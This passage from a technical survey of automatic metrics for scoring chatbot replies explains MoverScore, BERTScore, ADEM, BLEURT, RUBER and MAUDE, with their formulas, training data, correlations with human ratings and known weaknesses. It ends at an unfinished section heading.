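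$$\min_{F \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\, d(i,j) \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_j F_{ij} = u_i \;\text{ and }\; \sum_i F_{ij} = v_j$$

The matrix from the previous example shows the difference if we use similarity instead of distance and weight the tokens within each text equally, giving A and B 1/2 each and the reply's three tokens 1/3 each. The best plan sends all of token 1 to A, all of token 2 to B, and half of token 3 to each. The total similarity is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.65. Greedy matching lets any number of tokens match the same partner, but here A and B can each receive a total weight of only 1/2.

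Zhao and colleagues also gave more weight to rare tokens, combined the embeddings from BERT's last five layers, and fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On translations into English from seven languages, MoverScore had an average Pearson correlation of 0.743 with human ratings of single sentences, compared with 0.719 for BERTScore. But when Zhang and colleagues gave BERTScore the same embeddings and weights, it did slightly better than the single-word version of MoverScore on five of the seven languages. Most of the gain seems to come from the better embeddings, and very little from the more elaborate matching.

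MoverScore's tests included some dialogue, unlike BERTScore's original tests, but only of a narrow kind. In the two datasets, BAGEL and SFHOTEL, a system had to put given facts, such as details about a hotel, into words. No metric had a Spearman correlation above 0.3 with any of the human ratings. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the embeddings represent names and numbers poorly.

### Why a good reply can score low

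A good translation is a paraphrase of its reference, so a difference in meaning is usually a mistake. BERTScore was built for this situation and handles differences in wording well.

Chat is different because of the one-to-many problem. With the 911 reference "I will send someone right away", BERTScore can give credit to "An officer is on the way", which shares no words with it. "Was anything stolen?" could also be a good reply, but embeddings won't, and shouldn't, treat it as a paraphrase of a promise to send help. *MPCEval* (2026) shows a similar case from a group conversation, where BLEU and BERTScore gave low scores to a coherent generated turn that fitted the discussion, because it differed from the single human turn.

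BERTScore can also score a reply too highly because it doesn't take the conversation into account. Suppose the caller has just given an address, and the reference reply is "What is your phone number?" A chatbot that asks "What is your address?" has ignored what the caller said. Its reply still gets the same score as if the caller had never mentioned an address, and that score is likely to be high because the two questions are nearly identical in form.

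Negation is a related problem because embeddings can make sentences with opposite meanings look similar, as Oliva and colleagues warn. *MedMeta* (2026) had language models write conclusions from medical studies, once with the real evidence and once with negated evidence, and used BERTScore to compare them with the published conclusions. For Gemini Flash 2.5, F1 was 0.855 with the real evidence and 0.845 with the negated evidence. For four of the six model setups, the negated version scored slightly higher. All of the differences were about the size of the margins of error.

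### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

BERTScore remains popular. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 886 papers that used BERTScore. Two annotators also checked 50 papers by hand for statements of what quality each metric was meant to measure, and did not agree on a single one for BERTScore. Yang and colleagues still prefer BERTScore to BLEU and ROUGE where a reference exists, but their brief recommendations for dialogue omit it and instead list a measure of word variety, an LLM judge, and human ratings at least for safety.

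BERTScore can still be a good choice when a language model judge might be biased. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) compares systems that write replies to online customer reviews. GPT-4 was one of the systems and might have favoured its own replies as a judge, so the study used rescaled BERTScore instead. This avoids that bias, but it rewards any reply that resembles the human one.

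A frequent complaint about BERTScore is that its scores fall in a narrow range. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which tests language models on Greek school exams, average BERTScores ranged only from 64% to 71%. BERTScore gave one model 66% on an exam where an LLM judge gave it 31%. But a metric can rank systems well even when their scores differ little. *What Comes Next?* (2026) compared 32 setups for generating the continuation of a story. On a ten-point scale, BERTScore ranged from 8.02 to 9.08 and the average of three LLM judges ranged from 3.30 to 9.39, yet the two had a Spearman correlation of 0.704.

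*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined what these small differences reflect, using material fairly close to chat. Five language models answered 11,528 open-ended questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, and BERTScore compared each answer with the replies people had posted, keeping the best match. Average F1 was between 85.3% and 86.6%, depending on the model. When Krishnappa and colleagues replaced each answer with one to a different question, F1 was still 84.3%. After rescaling, the real answers scored 19.8% to 26.6% and the mismatched ones 13.8%. The mismatched answers probably stayed well above zero because each was compared with many replies, and the best of many poor matches can still score fairly well.

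BERTScore seemed to separate the five models, but mostly by length. Models with shorter average answers tended to score higher on precision. That makes sense, because a long answer has more tokens with no close counterpart in a short Reddit reply. The largest precision gap between two models was 0.63 standard deviations, and it shrank to 0.09 once Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for length. They had no human ratings, so the models may have been about equally good. But a researcher who saw only the unadjusted scores could easily have concluded that the models with shorter answers were better.

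BERTScore does better when the task is to tell matching texts from mismatched ones. In *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026), human peer reviews always scored higher against a machine-written review of the same paper than against one of a different paper. Reviews of different papers are easy to tell apart because they cover different subjects, but a chatbot developer usually has to compare several replies that are all on topic.

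### Reporting the model and settings

A BERTScore is hard to interpret without knowing its settings. The original BERTScore software uses layer 17 of RoBERTa-large for English by default, although its documentation recommends a newer model, DeBERTa, for better agreement with human ratings. Krishnappa and colleagues used layer 12 of RoBERTa-large. *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026) used a multilingual BERT because it compares translations in many languages. By default, the bertscore module in gec-metrics uses a small BERT and rescales the scores, while modern-bert-score uses ModernBERT and does not rescale them. Two papers can therefore report scores as different as 0.30 and 0.86 for replies of the same quality.

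Even the same model can produce different scores, because software updates sometimes change how it splits text into tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the code that their program prints with each result. It records the model, the layer, the software versions, and whether the scores use idf weighting or rescaling. Researchers should also say whether they report precision, recall or F1, because these were far apart on image captions. RoBERTa and BERT accept at most 510 tokens of text, and the program cuts off the rest. This rarely affects a single chat reply but can remove much of a long answer.

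## ADEM and BLEURT: training a model to predict human ratings

BERTScore follows a fixed formula, and human ratings only helped its developers to choose a layer. The alternative is regression, which means collecting texts that people have rated and training a model to predict the ratings. With $y_i$ for the human rating of text *i* and $\hat{y}_i$ for the model's prediction, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average squared error as small as possible:

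$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

In principle, a model trained to predict human ratings can learn whatever raters care about without anyone writing it down as a rule. It can also learn to give higher scores to replies with any other feature that happens to accompany high ratings in the training data, such as being short.

A model trained with squared error also tends to predict scores near the average when it is unsure. Suppose it can't distinguish two replies, and raters gave one of them 1 and the other 5. Predicting 3 for both gives a total squared error of 4 + 4 = 8, while predicting 5 for both gives 16.

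### ADEM

ADEM (Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model) was the first well-known metric for open-domain chat that was trained to predict human ratings. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, trained it on 4,104 rated replies to 1,026 Twitter contexts. The replies came from crowd workers and three models from the 2016 test: a TF-IDF retrieval model, the Dual Encoder and HRED. The crowd workers wrote new replies, separate from the references, so that ADEM could learn to compare a good reply with a different good reply.

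Other crowd workers rated each reply from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Lowe and colleagues collected only one rating per reply so that their budget would cover more replies. They had also tried more specific questions, but raters agreed poorly on how informative a reply was, with a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.63 for overall quality. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Ratings of whether a reply was on topic were more consistent, but they correlated at 0.72 with overall quality and so added little.

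ADEM takes the context, the reference and the reply as input, and turns each into an embedding with a hierarchical recurrent neural network. The lower part processes a message word by word and produces one vector for it. The upper part processes the message vectors in order and produces one vector for the whole text. Lowe and colleagues first trained the network as part of VHRED, a chatbot model that predicts the next message in a conversation. They then froze its weights and compressed its 2,000-number embeddings to 50 numbers each.

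With **c**, **g** and **r** for the embeddings of the context, reference and reply, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{c}^{\top} M \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{g}^{\top} N \mathbf{r} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

The first term measures how well the reply fits the context, and the second how well it fits the reference. The constants α and β put the initial scores between 1 and 5. *M* and *N* are 50-by-50 matrices, the only part of ADEM trained on the ratings. Both start as identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged, so an untrained ADEM just multiplies the embeddings together. Its scores before training had almost no correlation with human ratings.

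Lowe and colleagues used 2,872 rated replies for training and 616 for testing, with no context in both sets. These are the correlations on the test replies:

| Metric | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.051 | 0.120 |
| ROUGE | 0.096 | 0.147 |
| ADEM without the reference | 0.366 | 0.363 |
| ADEM without the context | 0.352 | 0.360 |
| ADEM | 0.428 | 0.436 |

Using the context alone worked about as well as using the reference alone, and using both worked somewhat better. ADEM also gave high scores to some good replies that share no words with the reference. People rated 237 of the test replies 4 or 5. When rescaled to the same range, the BLEU-2 and ROUGE scores were both below 2 for 146 of these replies, and ADEM scored 60 of those 146 above 4.

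At system level, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.954 with human ratings, compared with 0.308 for BLEU-2. The ADEM figure comes from only four data points, one for each source of replies, and one of those sources was human. ADEM had also trained on other replies from these sources, so it may partly have learned to recognise the sources.

Developers usually want to score a new chatbot, so Lowe and colleagues left each source out of the training data in turn and tested ADEM on that source's replies alone. The Spearman correlation was 0.216 for the human replies, 0.186 for TF-IDF, 0.151 for HRED and 0.026 for the Dual Encoder, which is no better than guessing. Some of the drop from 0.428 would probably have occurred anyway, because replies from one source vary less in quality than a mixture of all four.

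The ADEM study also explains much of BLEU-2's surprising lead in the 2016 Twitter test. In that dataset, every message began with a speaker marker, and BLEU counted these markers as matching words. When Lowe and colleagues removed them, BLEU-2's Spearman correlation fell from 0.358 to 0.065.

### Reversed replies and a linear score

Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, tested ADEM on Twitter replies that human raters had given an average of at least 4 out of 5. ADEM gave them an average of 2.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.34. Sai and colleagues then altered the replies or replaced them:

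| Reply | Average ADEM score | Share scoring above the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original human reply | 2.75 | |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Words in random order | 2.73 | 47% |
| Nouns only | 2.73 | 51% |
| Some words repeated | 2.70 | 38% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

Reversing the words left the average score unchanged but changed individual scores. The scores before and after had a Pearson correlation of 0.52, which, given their narrow spread, implies that a typical score moved by about a third of a point. About half the scores went up and half went down, so ADEM was sensitive to word order but did not consistently score the reversed replies lower.

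Sai and colleagues also searched for bad replies with high scores. They computed an embedding that would score well for a given context and reference, then looked for tweets with similar embeddings in a collection of 470,000. The highest-scoring tweets they found this way averaged 3.62 on ADEM. When they instead scored every tweet in the collection, the highest-scoring ones averaged 3.93. Human raters gave the top-scoring replies an average of 1.9.

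Part of the explanation lies in the scoring function. For a fixed context and reference, everything in the formula except the reply's embedding is constant, so it reduces to

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{r} - b, \qquad \mathbf{a} = \frac{M^{\top}\mathbf{c} + N^{\top}\mathbf{g}}{\beta}, \quad b = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

This is linear in **r**. If two replies score $s_1$ and $s_2$, a reply whose embedding lies halfway between theirs must score $(s_1 + s_2)/2$. So if two quite different replies are both excellent and score 5, any reply with an embedding between them also scores 5, even if it is nonsense. This is a serious restriction because chat contexts often have several very different good replies. Sai and colleagues suggest a non-linear function instead.

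Their explanation for the narrow range of scores is less convincing. They argue that multiplying embeddings together, as ADEM does, pushes them towards each other, and they found that 200,000 reply embeddings pointed in fairly similar directions. But ADEM's encoder was already frozen when the training on ratings began, so the scoring function can't have shaped its embeddings. Lowe and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that squared error makes ADEM predict scores near the average. A linear score also doesn't explain why ADEM's scores are insensitive to reversed words, because the encoder processes words in order. The training data probably matters more here, because people had written the replies from three of the four sources, so ADEM had little scrambled text to learn from.

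Ryan Lowe later reassessed ADEM on ML Retrospectives, a site where researchers look back at their own papers. A student had sent the team ADEM's scores for 84 handmade replies. Short replies averaged 3.5 whether or not they were relevant, while long relevant replies averaged 3.1 and replies the student labelled "trash" averaged 2.9. Lowe traces the preference for short replies to the crowd workers, who earned little and wrote the shortest replies that would pass. People rated those replies highly, so ADEM learned to score short replies highly too. The team had noticed the problem and adjusted the mix of reply lengths in training, but this probably did not fully solve it.

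Lowe also disclosed an experiment missing from the original paper. The team had tried ADEM on the rated Twitter replies from the 2016 test and found no correlation with the human ratings. Like ADEM's training data, these replies were tweets and came mostly from the same kinds of model, but computer science students had rated them instead of crowd workers. As far as Lowe knew, nobody had used ADEM to evaluate a dialogue system.

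### How BLEURT works

ADEM was trained on a few thousand ratings, using an encoder pretrained only on Twitter conversations. Three years later, *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) started from BERT and added a large amount of artificial training data.

BLEURT gives BERT the reference and the reply together, as one input. BERTScore runs the two texts through the model separately and compares the resulting embeddings afterwards, but in BLEURT every layer can relate the words of one text to the words of the other. BERT places a classification token at the start of its input, and the final embedding of this token, *v*, serves as a summary of the pair. A linear layer turns it into a score:

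$$\hat{y} = Wv + b$$

For the larger BERT model, *v* has 1,024 numbers. *W* has a weight for each, and *b* is a constant. Unlike ADEM's developers, Sellam and colleagues used the ratings to train the encoder as well as the final layer.

BLEURT's input does not include the conversation, so it can check whether a reply fits its context only by comparing the reply with the reference.

Sellam and colleagues train BLEURT in three stages. They start with BERT after its ordinary training on books and Wikipedia. They then train it on artificial sentence pairs, which need no human raters, and finally fine-tune it on human ratings of machine translations.

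For the second stage, they took 1.8 million segments of text from Wikipedia and produced about 6.5 million altered versions. They used three methods:

- Mask filling hides up to 15 tokens and has BERT fill the gaps. The result usually reads well but may mean something else.
- Back-translation translates the sentence into another language and back, which mostly gives a paraphrase, with some realistic translation errors.
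- Word dropping deletes a random number of words from about 30% of the sentences that the other two methods produced. This prepares BLEURT for systems that stop mid-sentence or output almost nothing.

The table illustrates what BLEURT learns from this, using the invented sentence "The committee approved the new bridge in March". It shows three possible alterations, the share of single words that match the original and, in the last column, the label a good classifier should choose for the relation between the two meanings.

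| Method | Altered sentence | Precision | Recall | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask filling | The committee rejected the new bridge in March | 0.88 | 0.88 | Contradiction |
| Back-translation | In March the committee gave the new bridge its approval | 0.70 | 0.88 | Entailment (it follows from the original) |
| Back-translation, then word dropping | In March the committee gave the bridge | 0.86 | 0.75 | Neutral |

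Word overlap alone would put the contradiction first and the accurate paraphrase behind it. BLEURT therefore has to predict several kinds of score for each pair. There are nine tasks:

| Task | What BLEURT predicts |
|---|---|
| BLEU | One score |
| ROUGE | Precision, recall and F-score |
| BERTScore | Precision, recall and F-score |
| Back-translation likelihood (four tasks) | How probable one sentence is as a back-translation of the other, through French and through German, in both directions |
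| Entailment | The probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral |
| Back-translation flag | Whether the altered sentence came from back-translation or mask filling |

The likelihood is a rough test of whether two sentences mean the same. Let *z* be the original, *z̃* the altered version and $z_{\text{fr}}^*$ the most probable French translation of *z*. The likelihood is then

$$\tau = \frac{\log P(\tilde{z} \mid z)}{|\tilde{z}|}, \qquad P(\tilde{z} \mid z) \approx P_{\text{fr} \to \text{en}}(\tilde{z} \mid z_{\text{fr}}^*)$$

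An exact calculation would sum the probabilities over every possible French sentence, which is impossible in practice, so Sellam and colleagues use only the most probable one. They divide by the length of *z̃* so that long sentences don't score low merely because they are long.

Each task has its own small output layer on top of *v*. For each sentence pair, the combined loss is a weighted sum of the losses on the nine tasks:

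$$L = w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2 + \dots + w_9 L_9$$

Training minimises the average of *L* over all the pairs. Each task's loss is squared error for numerical scores and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, for the entailment and flag tasks. The weights $w_1$ to $w_9$ set how much each task counts. Sellam and colleagues tried different combinations and kept the one that worked best on a set of rated translations.

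After this stage, BLEURT should have learned that swapping "approved" for "rejected" matters more than moving "in March". It learns to produce a quality score only in the third stage, as none of the nine earlier outputs measures overall quality. Here it trains on real examples from the WMT translation conference, each with a human reference, a machine translation and a human rating. A new output layer learns to predict the rating. According to Google Research's documentation, most raters had said how far they agreed that the translation "adequately expresses the meaning of the reference". A translation with "rejected" in place of "approved" would probably get a low rating, so what BLEURT learned earlier can help it predict the ratings.

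BLEURT is trained to judge how closely a sentence matches a reference in meaning, which is the wrong test for chat. The better it has learned this task, the lower it should score "Was anything stolen?" when the reference is a promise to send help, even though both can be good replies to the same message.

### Results on translation

On the WMT17 translations into English, BLEURT agreed better with human ratings than any other metric in the comparison. These are averages over seven source languages:

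| Metric | Kendall's tau | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence BLEU | 0.324 | 0.475 |
| BERTScore with BERT | 0.533 | 0.732 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 0.580 | 0.768 |
| BLEURT without the artificial pairs | 0.598 | 0.792 |
| BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.818 |

BERT fine-tuned on just 5,360 ratings, without the artificial pairs, beat BERTScore. The artificial pairs added 0.027, or 0.042 for a BLEURT based on the smaller BERT model.

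BLEURT's lead over BERTScore with RoBERTa fell from 0.045 on the 2017 data to 0.027 on the 2018 data and 0.018 on the 2019 data. On WMT's official measure for 2019, a variant of Kendall's tau that ignores pairs with similar ratings, the two metrics tied at 0.336.

Sellam and colleagues also tested which of the artificial tasks helped. They trained some versions on a single task and others on all but one. Predicting BERTScore, entailment or the back-translation likelihoods improved the final metric, while predicting BLEU or ROUGE made it worse, presumably because those scores agree less well with human judgement. The researchers kept both tasks in the released version because they might be useful for other kinds of text.

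### When the systems improve

Sellam and Parikh (2020), in *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*, name two ways a metric trained on ratings can go out of date. In domain drift, the new texts are of a different kind from the training texts. In quality drift, they are better than the training texts. A metric trained on the output of weak systems may be able to recognise gross errors but not to rank two good outputs.

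To simulate quality drift, Sellam and colleagues sorted the WMT17 translations by human rating into ten bins of equal size, with the worst in bin 1 and the best in bin 10. They selected poor translations for training and good ones for testing. A translation in bin *B* entered each set with the probability

$$P_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{B^{\alpha}}, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{(11 - B)^{\alpha}}$$

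The skew factor α, which is unrelated to the α in ADEM's formula, sets the strength of the drift. At α = 0 there is no drift. At α = 1, a translation in the best bin has a 1 in 10 chance of entering the training set. At α = 3 the chance is 1 in 1,000, so the training set consists almost entirely of bad translations.

Without the artificial pairs, BLEURT fell below BERTScore when the training data had a skew of 1, and below sentence BLEU, which counts shared words, from 1.5 onwards. With the artificial pairs, BLEURT stayed ahead of both until the skew reached 3. Some of the decline may be due to having less training data, because a higher skew also leaves fewer ratings. At a skew of 3, only 11.9% of the original 5,344 remained. All the metrics also did worse as the test translations improved, since texts of similar quality are harder to rank.

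Drift is a problem for chatbots because they have changed so much. The models that supplied ADEM's training replies produced short and often irrelevant messages, so a metric could do well by spotting replies that made no sense. Current chatbots rarely fail that way, so a metric has to detect smaller differences to rank their replies, and the old ratings contain little information about those differences. Training on artificial pairs made BLEURT more robust to better translations, but those pairs only show differences between a sentence and an altered copy, while a better chat reply may not resemble the reference.

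BLEURT can adapt to some new tasks with little data. Sellam and colleagues tested it on WebNLG, where systems turn database facts into sentences. Before training on any WebNLG ratings, BLEURT performed about as well as BERTScore. A version not trained on translation ratings was competitive after training on 836 WebNLG examples. But a WebNLG output must express the same facts as its reference, so this task is much closer to translation than to chat.

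### BLEURT-20 and other versions

The first public versions of BLEURT handled only English. Since October 2021, Google Research has recommended BLEURT-20, which grew out of *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021). BLEURT-20 replaces BERT with RemBERT, a 579-million-parameter model trained on text in 104 languages.

BLEURT-20 is still trained on ratings of translations. According to Google's guide *BLEURT Checkpoints*, the fine-tuning data contains about 430,000 rated pairs from WMT and 160,000 artificial ones. The artificial pairs are either "perfect", with the reference copied as the output, or "catastrophic", with random tokens as the output. The model's scores usually fall between 0, for random output, and 1, for a perfect match.

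Pu and colleagues made smaller versions of BLEURT-20 for people without a powerful computer. They used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the scores of a large one. Without a graphics processor, BLEURT-20 takes about 80 minutes to score 1,000 pairs, and the smallest version takes less than 3 minutes. The smallest version agrees less with human ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.191 on translations into English, compared with 0.228 for BLEURT-20.

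Scores from different versions of BLEURT are not comparable, so a paper that reports them needs to name the version. If the user doesn't specify one, Google's software loads a tiny test model that Google describes in its documentation as very inaccurate. The software distributed by Hugging Face also defaults to a tiny model.

Google has since moved on to other metrics for translation, and *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes its two entries in the 2025 WMT competition. But researchers still use BLEURT on dialogue. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* compares it with LaBSE, which measures the similarity of sentence embeddings. In one output about a video game, the system gave the age rating twice, the second time wrongly. LaBSE scored this at 0.92 and BLEURT at a more reasonable 0.61. In another conversation, the system had to express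 agreement and produced "Sure." This was acceptable, but BLEURT gave it 0.09, which is far too low for evaluating a chatbot, while LaBSE gave it 0.56. The paper attributes BLEURT's low score to its sensitivity to nuance, because references such as "I totally understand" are more emphatic.

### Training on dialogue ratings

Google's software lets users fine-tune BLEURT on their own ratings, including ratings of chatbot replies. This would address the problem of unsuitable ratings, but BLEURT would still score each reply without its context. *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (Zhao, Lala and Kawahara, 2020) instead presents a regression metric that takes the context and the reply and needs no reference.

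Their metric uses RoBERTa-large, the same model that BERTScore uses by default for English. RoBERTa turns the context and reply together into one vector, which a small neural network converts into a score between 1 and 5. Training again had several stages. Starting from the pretrained RoBERTa, Zhao and colleagues trained the metric to tell real replies from randomly chosen ones, which needs no ratings. They then fine-tuned it on 720 rated replies to DailyDialog contexts. Four crowd workers had rated how appropriate each reply was, and the researchers removed outlying ratings.

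On 90 test replies, the metric did much better than ADEM. It also used far more of the scale, as the standard deviation of its scores shows:

| | Pearson | Spearman | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADEM | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa metric | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Human ratings | | | 1.42 |

With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.64 runs from about 0.50 to 0.75. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because some replies were taken at random from other conversations, and such replies are often obviously wrong.

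Zhao and colleagues attribute their metric's improvement to three changes: dropping the reference, training first without ratings, and using RoBERTa. Their results suggest that RoBERTa contributed most. When they made the first two changes to an older metric, RUBER, its Pearson correlation rose only from 0.37 to 0.43. It reached 0.45 when they kept the reference.

The best argument for dropping the reference comes from excluding the original human replies, which made up 13 of the 90 test replies and also served as the references. A reference-based metric scores these correctly almost automatically because it compares a text with itself. Without them, ADEM's Pearson correlation dropped from 0.34 to 0.25, while the RoBERTa metric's dropped only from 0.64 to 0.62. Zhao and colleagues also attribute ADEM's narrow range of scores to the reference, but a version of ADEM that used only the context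 had an even narrower range on the full test set.

With a good language model, a small set of ratings can be enough to train a metric. Training on about 100 rated replies gave almost the same performance as training on all 720. After training only on DailyDialog, the metric reached a Pearson correlation of 0.69 on PersonaChat. Training on PersonaChat and testing on DailyDialog gave only 0.50, so success on one new dataset does not guarantee success on another. The scores had almost no correlation with grammatical correctness (0.09). This is less of a flaw than it seems, because the raters' own judgements of appropriateness depended only weakly on grammar.

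These replies came from models of 2020 or earlier. A more recent attempt shows how much harder regression can be with newer chatbots. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, entered a competition to predict human ratings of whole conversations on ten qualities, such as relevance and empathy. They trained a separate regression model for each quality, based on ModernBERT, which can process much longer texts than BERT. The organisers supplied only 185 rated conversations, so the team added 244 from two older datasets. The average chatbot turn was 12 words long in one older dataset and 19 in the other, compared with 130 in the organisers' training data and 193 in the test data.

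The regression models' scores correlated well with human ratings of some qualities on conversations held back from training, but less well on the test set. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the models had learned peculiarities of the training conversations. They also point out that the test set's ratings used different scales. A change of scale alone would not affect a Spearman correlation, but the raters or their instructions may also have been different. According to *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025), only two teams entered, and the best average result came from the organisers' own baseline, a language model with 8 billion parameters prompted to rate the conversations.

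## RUBER and its successors: telling real replies from mismatched ones

Human ratings are scarce, but recorded conversations are plentiful, and a metric can be trained on them without any ratings. For each context, the true next turn is a positive example, and a turn drawn at random from another conversation is a negative one. The model learns to give the true turn the higher score. RUBER is trained only in this way, while the RoBERTa metric at the end of the previous section was trained this way first and then on ratings.

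### How RUBER works

*RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) has two halves. The referenced half compares the reply with a reference, using fixed word embeddings. For each text, it takes the highest and lowest values in each dimension across the words and joins them into one vector. The two words in the earlier vector extrema example, (0.1, 0.9) and (−0.8, 0.2), become (0.1, 0.9, −0.8, 0.2) instead of (−0.8, 0.9). The score is the cosine similarity between the reply's vector and the reference's.

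The unreferenced half compares the reply with the context, which in RUBER is just the previous message. A recurrent network reads each text forwards and backwards and turns it into an embedding, **c** for the context and **r** for the reply. A second network receives both embeddings and the product $\mathbf{c}^{\top} M \mathbf{r}$, where *M* is a matrix learned in training, and outputs a score *s* between 0 and 1. With $r^-$ for the random reply, training minimises the margin loss

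$$J = \max\{0,\; \Delta - s(c, r) + s(c, r^-)\}$$

The margin Δ is how far the real reply's score should exceed the random reply's. Suppose Δ is 0.3 and the context is "Someone broke into my house." The real reply, "When was this break-in?", scores 0.6, and the random one, "I'll have the soup, please", scores 0.5. The loss is 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2, so training adjusts the model to widen the gap. Once the scores are 0.7 and 0.2, the loss is max{0, −0.2} = 0, and this triplet no longer changes the model.

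Scores of 0.4 and 0.1 would also bring the loss to 0. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two replies to the same context, so a good reply might score 0.9 in one conversation and 0.4 in another. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this weakness in their own metric, GRADE, which uses the same kind of loss.

Tao and colleagues rescale RUBER's two halves to run from 0 to 1, then combine them by taking the minimum, maximum, arithmetic mean or geometric mean. A good reply that doesn't resemble the reference might score 0.2 on the referenced half and 0.8 on the unreferenced half. The four rules would give it 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4.

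They trained RUBER on about 1.45 million message-reply pairs from the Chinese forum Douban. Nine volunteers rated replies from two chatbots as bad, borderline or good. These are the Pearson correlations with their ratings:

| Metric | Retrieved replies | Generated replies |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.224 | −0.001 |
| Referenced half | 0.284 | 0.343 |
| Cosine between message and reply, no training | 0.225 | 0.381 |
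| Unreferenced half | 0.428 | 0.414 |
| Blend: minimum | 0.443 | 0.453 |
| Blend: geometric mean | 0.456 | 0.452 |
| Blend: arithmetic mean | 0.459 | 0.451 |
| Blend: maximum | 0.326 | 0.387 |

Every combination of RUBER's two scores except their maximum correlated better with human ratings than either score alone. These correlations came close to the average correlation between two volunteers' ratings, which was 0.493 for retrieved replies and 0.469 for generated ones. On generated replies, though, the trained network was only slightly better than an untrained measure of how similar the reply is to the message.

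### BERT-RUBER

Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues (2019), in *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings*, changed three parts of the unreferenced half. They used BERT embeddings in place of Word2Vec, and replaced the recurrent network with max pooling, which keeps the highest value in each dimension. They also replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy:

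$$L = -\log s(c, r) - \log\left(1 - s(c, r^-)\right)$$

For scores of 0.7 and 0.2 this is still 0.58, so training keeps pushing real replies towards 1 and random ones towards 0.

The models were trained on DailyDialog and tested on 300 replies from one chatbot, each rated for appropriateness by three crowd workers. RUBER's original unreferenced half had a Pearson correlation of 0.28 with the human ratings. BERT embeddings alone raised it to 0.38, and combining them with max pooling and cross-entropy raised it to 0.55. Max pooling and cross-entropy without BERT gave 0.25, so they helped only in combination with the better embeddings. The 0.55 is also the best result of twelve versions tested on the same 300 replies, so it is probably a little inflated.

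Adding the referenced half made the metric worse, contrary to the Douban results. The best blend reached 0.49, while taking the minimum of the two scores, which had worked well on Douban, gave 0.05. Ghazarian and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the data or the language.

### What the negative examples teach

Suppose a model trained with cross-entropy, on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, learned its task perfectly. Its score would be

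$$s(c, r) = \frac{P(r \mid c)}{P(r \mid c) + Q(r \mid c)}$$

where *P* is the probability that *r* really follows *c*, and *Q* the probability that training presents *r* as a negative example for *c*. The score therefore depends as much on the researcher's choice of negatives as on the conversations.

MAUDE, a reference-free metric, provides a clear demonstration. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, encode each turn with a small version of BERT and run a recurrent network over the turns, so that the model can learn how conversations usually progress. They train it contrastively, with one real reply set against several kinds of negative. Some are damaged copies of the real reply, with words shuffled, dropped or repeated. Others are fluent but mismatched, such as a random turn or a chatbot's reply to a different context.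 Sinha and colleagues also trained versions on only one of these groups. Here are the average scores on PersonaChat:

| Reply | Trained on damaged replies | Trained on mismatched replies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reply | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Random turn | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Real reply, words shuffled | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Real reply, words repeated | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

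The version trained on damaged replies barely detects whether a reply is relevant, because none of its negative examples were fluent. It penalizes scrambled words much more than the version trained on mismatched replies does.

Sinha and colleagues then compared the full MAUDE metric with human ratings of whole conversations, averaging its scores over the turns. Its mean Spearman correlation over eight qualities was 0.244, compared with 0.199 for RUBER's unreferenced half. The correlation was highest for inquisitiveness, at 0.728. For making sense, the quality closest to appropriateness, it was only 0.208, lower than the 0.256 for a simpler BERT model without the network over turns.

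Random turns are also too easy to reject. A turn from another conversation is usually about something else, so a model can reject it by checking whether it shares a topic with the context. Chatbots' replies are mostly on topic but contain other kinds of mistakes. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) collected examples in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*. When asked about plans for Monday, a chatbot describes what it did yesterday. When asked what starting salary it expects, it offers to pay extra for overtime, as an employer would.

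A random turn can also happen to be a good reply, and training then teaches the model to give it a low score. This seems to be the smaller problem. Sai and colleagues excluded short, generic turns when they sampled negatives for DailyDialog++, and annotators who checked 500 of the remaining turns found 95% of them irrelevant.

### Harder negatives and extra positives

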